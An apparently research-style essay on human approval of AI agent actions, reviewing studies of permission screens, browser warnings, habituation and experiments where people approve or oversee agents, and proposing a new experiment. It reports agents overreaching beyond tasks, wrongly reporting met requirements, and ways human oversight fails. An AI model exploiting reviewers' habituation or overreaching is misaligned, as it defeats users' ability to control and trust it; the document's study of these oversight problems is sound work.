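At 10:02, the architecture firm's host application finds that `rm drafts/2025-*` would delete 12 files and asks for approval. At 10:05, a colleague moves 35 finished floor plans into the same folder, all with names beginning with `2025-`. The user approves the request at 10:06. By 10:07, when the host application is ready to run the command, the command would delete 47 files.

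| Check at 10:07 | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the command have the same fingerprint? | Yes |
| Is the approval unused? | Yes |
| Is the approval less than 15 minutes old? | Yes |
| Does the command match the same files? | No: 47 instead of 12 |

Only the fresh list of files reveals the problem. The host application should stop and send a new request that starts with the difference:

"You approved deleting 12 files, but the command would now delete 47. The 35 new files are finished floor plans that Mira Olsen added at 10:05. They are not in last night's backup, so you could not restore them."

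The answer in the undo field has changed along with the count, so a request that updated only the count would still mislead the user. Terraform can't compare two plans directly, but a reply in the forum thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests saving the old and new plans as text and comparing those.

The host application could also replace the pattern with the names of the 12 approved files, which would leave the 35 new ones alone. It would still need a fingerprint of each file's contents, in case someone had saved a finished plan under a draft's name. Since someone could also do that between the check and the deletion, the host application could move the 12 files to a folder that only it can change, check their contents there, and then delete them.

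Some differences between the approved action and what would run don't need a new approval. If a colleague had already deleted one of the 12 drafts, the command would delete the remaining 11, all of which the user had agreed to lose. Asking again would add to the user's habituation to approval requests for no benefit. But partly carrying out an approved transfer between two accounts could take money from one without adding it to the other. The host application therefore needs a rule for each type of action. A deletion can go ahead if it affects only files on the approved list, while a transfer has to match the approval exactly.

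## Evidence from security warnings and app permissions

An accurate approval request helps only if people read it and make better decisions because of it. The closest older evidence comes from studies of phone permission screens and web browser security warnings in the 2010s. Those products have changed since, and none of the studies involved an AI agent.

### Permission lists on early Android phones

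In 2012, anyone who installed an app on an Android phone saw a list of the permissions it requested and could either accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. About 17% of the survey respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people in the laboratory whose attention the researchers could assess, 4 (also 17%) looked at the list, 10 knew about it but didn't look, and 10 had never noticed it.

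Few people understood the permissions. Of 302 respondents who each answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, only 8 (3%) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though 53% of the answers included at least one correct option.

Some of the errors probably came from the layout. Android listed the permission to make phone calls below a heading in much larger type, "Services that cost you money". About 32% of respondents thought the permission let the app charge purchases to their credit card, almost as many as the 35% who chose phone calls. An approval request with "Destructive action" in large type and the actual effect in small type below could mislead people in the same way.

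### Showing people their own data

Harbach (2014), in *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures*, tested a screen that replaced these abstract labels with examples of what the app could access. For storage access, it showed the user's own photos, one after another, with a warning that the app could delete them. For other permissions, it showed three of the user's contacts, three recent calls, or the phone's location on a satellite image.

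Harbach ran two experiments. In the laboratory, 36 people used their own phones and a copy of Google's app store, and half of them saw the new screen. Each participant made six choices between two similar apps, one of which asked for more permissions than it needed, and could also install neither. In the online version, 332 people made the same six choices for an imaginary friend called John, with invented photos and contacts.

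In the laboratory, the share of people who installed neither app rose in all six cases, by 11 to 39 percentage points, though the pattern of choices differed significantly in only three. Online, it differed significantly in five. Averaging the online results over the six choices gives these figures:

| Choice | Ordinary screen | Screen with examples |
|---|---|---|
| The app with more permissions | 46.6% | 32.3% |
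| The app with fewer permissions | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Neither | 7.4% | 21.2% |

The new screen made people more cautious, but they mostly responded by installing nothing. The clearest example is a choice between two note-taking apps, one requesting two permissions and the other eight. With the new screen, the share of people choosing the two-permission app fell from 79% to 58%, while the share choosing the eight-permission app stayed at 13%.

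Participants showed better judgement in other choices. When one of two games requested no permissions, its share rose from 49% to 68%. A weather app that requested the phone's location lost little support, and one participant said the request made sense. Harbach also argues that people who installed neither app would probably have looked for another later.

Online, 57 of the 175 people who saw the examples rated their fear that John would lose personal data at the highest level, compared with 13 of the 157 who saw the ordinary screen. The most frightened participants spent about twice as long looking at the permissions, whichever screen they saw. Even so, the median viewing time with the new screen was only 5.3 seconds online and 2.4 seconds in the laboratory.

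Fear may be a poor way to get attention, particularly when the event is unlikely. Harbach acknowledges that few apps would simply delete someone's photos. *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* (Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes, 2025) found the same difficulty across 97 papers in making people aware of a risk without making them anxious about it.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the examples, because Harbach rewrote the descriptions and enlarged the headings too. The online participants saw a stranger's data, so a concrete example may work even when it isn't personal. Personal data doesn't always help. Harbach cites a study by Serge Egelman in which a login dialog showed people the details from their Facebook profile that a website would receive. Most people ignored the details. Harbach suggests that they cared less because they had already shared this information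 online.

### How often people ignore browser warnings

A browser shows a warning when a site may contain malicious software, when it may be a phishing site (one that imitates another site to steal passwords), or when the connection may not be secure. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), used data from the Firefox and Chrome browsers to see what people did after more than 25 million such warnings. The table shows how often they continued to the site anyway:

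| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Insecure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These results were more encouraging than those of earlier laboratory studies, in which 55% to 80% of participants ignored similar Firefox warnings about insecure connections. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, for instance because they felt safe there. Experiments on approval requests could have the same problem if participants know the files aren't theirs.

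A high rate of users continuing past a warning isn't always bad. Warnings about malicious software and phishing were almost always correct, so nearly everyone should have turned back. But warnings about insecure connections often came from a site's configuration mistake, and the data could not show which ones were real attacks.

The gap between the browsers also depends on how often each one asked. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would record one refusal and one approval, an approval rate of 50%, while Chrome would record one refusal and nine approvals, a rate of 90%. Comparisons of approval rates between host applications also have to allow for differences in how often each application asks.

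People clicked "Help me understand" for extra information on only 1.6% of Chrome's connection warnings, and nobody in the data opened Firefox's "Technical Details". If an approval request puts "and all 8,600 of their orders" behind a link, most approvers will probably never see it.

### Changing behaviour without improving understanding

Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested the new wording and layout separately (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015).

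The old text explained that the computer's operating system did not trust the issuer of the site's security certificate. The new text warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. Survey respondents saw one of the texts and chose whether a hacker might read their email or their computer might get malicious software if they ignored the warning while checking email. The first answer is correct, and 37.7% chose it with the old text, compared with 49.2% with the new text, which is about what guessing would produce.

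The new text didn't help people work out which data was at risk either. When the warning was about Facebook, 75% of respondents thought a hacker could also see their bank statements and the documents on their computer. The designers had wanted text that was short, simple and specific, but had to leave out some detail to keep it short.

The new layout made it easier to leave than to continue. A bright blue button took people back to safety, while the link to continue appeared only after they clicked "Advanced". The researchers compared four versions in pre-release copies of Chrome, with over 4,000 warnings for each:

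| Text | Layout | People who turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording added 1.2 percentage points, and the new layout with a grey background added another 26.2. So a large change in behaviour is no evidence that people have understood a message. A host application could get more refusals by hiding the "Allow" button, or more approvals by making it large and blue, without helping anyone understand what the agent is about to do.

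### Reasons that make people more likely to agree

Since late 2015, Android has asked for sensitive permissions while an app is running, and the developer can explain why the app needs them. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) tested these explanations with 473 participants and working mock-ups of 30 apps. Each participant saw four requests. The requests appeared either when the app opened or when it needed the permission, with or without a reason.

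A typical reason was that the app needed the camera to take new photos. Giving a reason multiplied the odds of agreement (the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of refusing) by 2.7. People granted 74% of requests that appeared at launch without a reason, and 92% of those that appeared at the relevant moment with one. They felt better informed when they had a reason, but when the researchers asked what the reason had been, only 49% of answers were at least partly correct.

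Another 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had written the explanation, when it came from the app's developer. Users could similarly wrongly assume that the host application had checked an agent's explanation of its own action.

Harbach's examples made people more likely to refuse, while these reasons made them more likely to agree. This may be because Harbach's participants saw what an app could take, whereas these participants saw what they would get in return. An approval request that gives only the agent's purpose could therefore encourage approval, and one that lists only possible damage could encourage refusal.

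Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, in *The Power of Words* (2025), kept the design of the request the same and varied only the wording. They showed each of 960 participants four requests drawn from 320 versions. The table compares the effects of four changes, with feelings measured on a seven-point scale:

| Change in wording | Odds of agreeing | Feeling informed |
|---|---|---|
| A specific purpose instead of "to work correctly" | No clear change | Up 0.16 |
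| A promise not to collect or transfer personal data | Multiplied by 1.43 | Up 0.24 |
| A reminder that the user can change the permission later | Multiplied by 1.28 | No clear change |
| A mention of the privacy policy on the company's website | No clear change | Up 0.11 |

The promise worked without any evidence that it was true, and mentioning a privacy policy made people feel better informed without giving them any information. The specific purpose was the most useful addition, but it had no clear effect on decisions. Participants were no more or less likely to agree when the request stated a consequence of refusing, such as being unable to attach photos to posts. The experiment did not test the effect of stating a harm that would follow from agreeing.

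The reminder closely resembles the "Can you undo it?" field of an approval request. If people agree more readily to a decision they think they can reverse, a false or incomplete answer in that field is especially dangerous. For example, someone who reads "Yes, from last night's backup" might approve a deletion that also destroys this morning's work, which the backup doesn't include.

### Habituation over time

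The permission study by Felt and colleagues gives an early sign of habituation. Of the ten laboratory participants who knew about Android's permission list but didn't look at it, three said they used to look and had stopped. Another participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location, because so many did. At the time, about 90% of apps showed at least one permission.

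Akhawe and Felt also found, in browser data, that people paid less attention where warnings were more frequent. In Chrome, 56% of connection warnings were for an untrusted certificate issuer, the most common problem, and people continued past 82% of these warnings. Another 18% were for expired certificates, and people continued past 57% of those. Frequency may not be the only cause of the difference, because an expired certificate can also surprise people on a site that used to work.

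Chrome's redesigned connection warning, by contrast, kept its effect. People turned back after 37% of warnings before the release, 62% in the first weeks after it, and 61% about four months later. But most users saw at most one of these warnings a month, whereas someone working with an agent might see dozens of approval requests in an afternoon. At that rate, the effect might fade within a day.

Harbach chose the examples at random for each installation, hoping that new photos and names would keep people's attention. That is plausible, but the experiments couldn't test it because each participant used the screen in only one session. Harbach also expects people to tire of extreme examples if the harm never happens. Carreira and colleagues list the shortage of long-term studies as a gap across the field.

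Effect descriptions change from one request to the next. One might list 12 floor plans and the next 1,904 customers. But the layout and buttons stay the same, and after 50 harmless requests a person may stop reading the part that changes.

### How well the results carry over to agents

An app permission covers future actions. Someone who lets an app read their photos doesn't know which ones it will read or when, so the permission screen can only describe what might happen. An agent's request usually concerns one action, and a program can often work out exactly which files it would delete. A list of 12 files should be easier to judge than Harbach's warning that an app could delete any photo on the phone, and it needn't be as frightening.

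People using an agent could also be more willing to approve than Harbach's participants were, because refusing an agent's action interrupts work they asked for. Someone choosing an app can usually refuse one and find another with little trouble.

The biggest limitation is that most of these studies measured how often people refused or turned back, not whether they made the correct decision. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, 10 of them harmful, and two approval screens each lead to 20 refusals. With one screen, people refuse 9 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. With the other, they refuse 2 harmful requests and 18 harmless ones, which is no better than refusing at random. Measuring only the refusal rate would not show any difference between the two screens.

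Elbitar and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation in reverse. They measured how often people agreed, but the requests had no right answer, so a higher rate could mean that people had understood a reasonable request or trusted a reassuring sentence. To tell these apart, researchers have to include both actions people should approve and actions they should refuse, and score the two separately. Wu and colleagues did this for a language model by pairing each dangerous task with a harmless counterpart.

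## Evidence from people approving agent actions

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its approval requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Both figures exclude actions that never led to a request. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about some shell commands.

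A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 1 request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer still approves 99% of requests. To find out whether people notice harmful requests, researchers have to include some on purpose.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers as they worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated approver, a language model, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

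That decline fits habituation, though people who click through requests quickly may also reach their fiftieth sooner. The testers could have been less careful because none of their own files were at risk, or more careful because they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic used the results to justify making automated approval the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers judged the text of a command, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better with a description of its effects.

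Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more closely because plans are in ordinary language or because they see fewer of them, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they want the work done differently.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers' approval rate for coding agents' pull requests also rose, by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot and 3.8 for Devin. Reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents may have written better code.

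### What developers say about their own habits

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of the developers, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

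Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful when approving their agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. This difference could be due to chance.

Developers who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve actions more casually.

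Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines that changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. They recommend that agents preview what an action will change, but leave others to test the hypothesis that previews lead to "closer review and better decisions, not only to more confidence".

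For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. By their own account, participants' decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. A description of the action's effects could supply much of this information if people read it, though approving a familiar command at a glance can be sensible.

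### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested their approval screen, built on four principles, against three others. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one 12 requests, for 960 decisions in all. The agents' tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and took up to 12 steps. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

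Each volunteer used one of these screens:

1. **Short description:** a brief statement of the next action.
2. **Exact call:** the tool's arguments as well.
3. **Log:** the exact call, the user's original instructions, and everything the agent had done so far, in order of time.
4. **Consequence:** the same facts as the log, with a statement that connected the pending action to the earlier steps that mattered.

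| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third. Unsafe approvals fell another 8.3 points when the same facts were organised around the consequence, or 7.9 after adjusting for differences between people and scenarios. The 95% credible interval, which very probably contains the true difference, runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The consequence statement probably helped, but it may have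 made no difference.

The 22.5-point difference may overstate how much information would help real users, because the first two screens left out the user's restriction. Someone who hasn't seen the words "summary totals only" has little reason to stop an agent from sending raw invoice rows to an auditor. A real user would have written that restriction and might remember it.

Volunteers were better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones when they saw the consequence screen, an effect the studies of app permissions couldn't show. They refused 37 more of the 120 unsafe requests than volunteers who saw the short description, and only 7 more of the 120 harmless ones. They also approved two fewer harmless requests than volunteers who saw the log, but that difference is too small to interpret.

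Volunteers took twice as long to decide with the consequence screen as with the short description, but about 5 seconds less than with the log. For someone who answers 100 requests a day, the extra 17 seconds per decision compared with the short description would add up to about 28 minutes. Volunteers also found the consequence screen and the log much more demanding than the short description.

The consequence statement made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement, but with only 30 requests per screen, a real benefit could have gone undetected. If an agent copies raw invoice rows into one file, merges it with another, and builds the attachment from the result, a single sentence about the attachment may leave out the step that would have alerted the reader. Hossain and colleagues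 suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases.

### Rules written in advance

Another approach is to ask people less often. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Many of the proposals let users set their own policies. Yan tested what happens when people write these policies.

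The participants were 113 US adults who don't work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day that included sorting email and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the person, including every action that overreached. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four categories, such as deleting something or accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

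| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked less than the second group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not clearly save time, because people had to write the rules first.

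People wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask" rules that left the decision until the agent proposed an action. The rest were 16 "never" rules and 10 "allow" rules. Under the "ask" rules, participants were asked about 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

In this simulated day, every action that accessed private information was overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked all of these actions without hindering the task. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". They didn't know in advance what would happen that day, so it was reasonable not to rule out access entirely.

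When people with rules were asked to approve an overreaching action, they did so 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but the experiment can't test that. The comparison is also uneven, because people with rules saw only the actions that their rules had sent back to them.

All three groups read the same plain-language descriptions of the actions, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The experiment therefore compares ways of making a decision, not descriptions with commands, so it can't show which of those is better. It does show that people can read a clear description and still approve an action they never asked for.

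Some of that overreach was probably welcome. In the group that approved each action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group's approval rate for overreach falls from 40% to 32%. But 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. The files and messages weren't real, which may have made people more relaxed.

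Other approvals contradicted what people had said they wanted. Before the simulated day began, participants said whether the agent should do each example action automatically, ask about it or never do it. People with rules later received requests for 56 overreach actions that matched a "never" answer, and they approved 24 of them.

Anthropic found a related weakness in its automated approver. In most of the wrongly approved dangerous actions that its engineers examined, the model had detected the danger but mistakenly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might interpret "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. This is another reason to include the user's own words in an approval request.

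### Displays that raised confidence more than accuracy

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who check an agent's work after it has finished. A mistake in checking is easier to undo than a mistaken approval of a deletion, but in both cases the person has to rely on a description of the agent's actions. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, part of a system called Magentic-UI, operated a web browser.

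One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. The estimate was in the agent's record, but the record was long and repetitive.

The second study compared shorter summaries. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These percentages aren't directly comparable because each display came with different tasks, so the reasons people gave are more informative. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, even though the agent had carried out one of them badly.

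For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Each person judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary record, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

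People found errors faster but were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident in their mistakes. The study had 12 participants, so the estimates of all these differences are imprecise. The rise in confidence is still worrying, because confident people have less reason to check again.

The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. It relied on the agent's own record, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the consequence statements were always correct, and people's confidence matched their results better with the consequence screen than with the log. The two studies differ in many other ways, but both findings are what you would expect if people trust a clear display whether or not it is right.

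Other recent studies also found that people can be active and confident but still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents' work. The participants ran tests and inspected results, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Are You Sure?* (2026) reports that many of its 303 participants didn't notice when an agent was being used to deceive them. It recommends warnings that interrupt people and checks that take little effort.

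Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers, and its results are less encouraging for designers. The oversight method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct those actions.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

None of these experiments compared a command with a description of its effects while keeping everything else the same. They also differ in ways that make their results hard to combine:

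| Experiment | Participants | Unsafe or wrong items | Errors in the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | Not applicable: testers saw commands |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 50% | None |
| Yan | 113 paid participants | 39% (overreach) | None |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 employees | 50% | Some, copied from the agent's record |

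The consequence screen's usefulness depends heavily on the share of requests that are unsafe. Suppose someone using it receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe. At the rates Hossain and colleagues measured, that person would approve 2 of the unsafe requests and refuse about 140 of the harmless ones. Few people would tolerate that many interruptions to their own work. By comparison, Claude Code users refuse only 3% of requests. People using the screen would probably become less suspicious, and nobody knows how much of its benefit would remain.

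Making unsafe requests rare also means an experiment needs many more requests in total. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%, researchers would need about 460 unsafe requests per screen, nearly four times as many as Hossain and colleagues had. They would need even more if each person judged several, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. If 1 request in 100 were unsafe, researchers would need 46,000 requests per screen to include 460 unsafe ones.

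Planting one dangerous request in each person's session, as Anthropic did, is more practical. An experiment with two groups of 460 people would still be smaller than Anthropic's. One group could see the command, and the other could see the command with a description of its effects. A third group could see only the description, to test whether seeing the command helps people catch mistakes in the description. A fourth could see the command with unrelated text as long as the description. Zhao and colleagues found that even irrelevant feedback made an agent follow safety rules better, and people might likewise benefit from anything that slows them down.

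The experiment would also need to vary four other things:

- **How rare unsafe requests are.** People who expect one in every two may read more closely than people who expect one in 100.
- **How many harmless requests come first.** Researchers should choose the position of the unsafe request at random, so that fast clickers don't distort the result.
- **What people have to lose.** Participants could work on something they care about, with a hidden backup so that a wrong approval does no lasting harm.
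- **Whether the description is correct.** Some descriptions should leave out an effect, and others should include one that won't occur.

Each unsafe request would need a matching harmless request, like those Wu and colleagues used to test Caper. Researchers should measure time and confidence for both.

The incorrect descriptions are the most important addition. If a description doesn't mention that a command deletes a folder, people might approve a command they would have questioned if they had seen it without the description. An experiment with only correct descriptions would measure the benefit of descriptions but miss this harm. Hossain and colleagues call a study of deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries a necessary next step.
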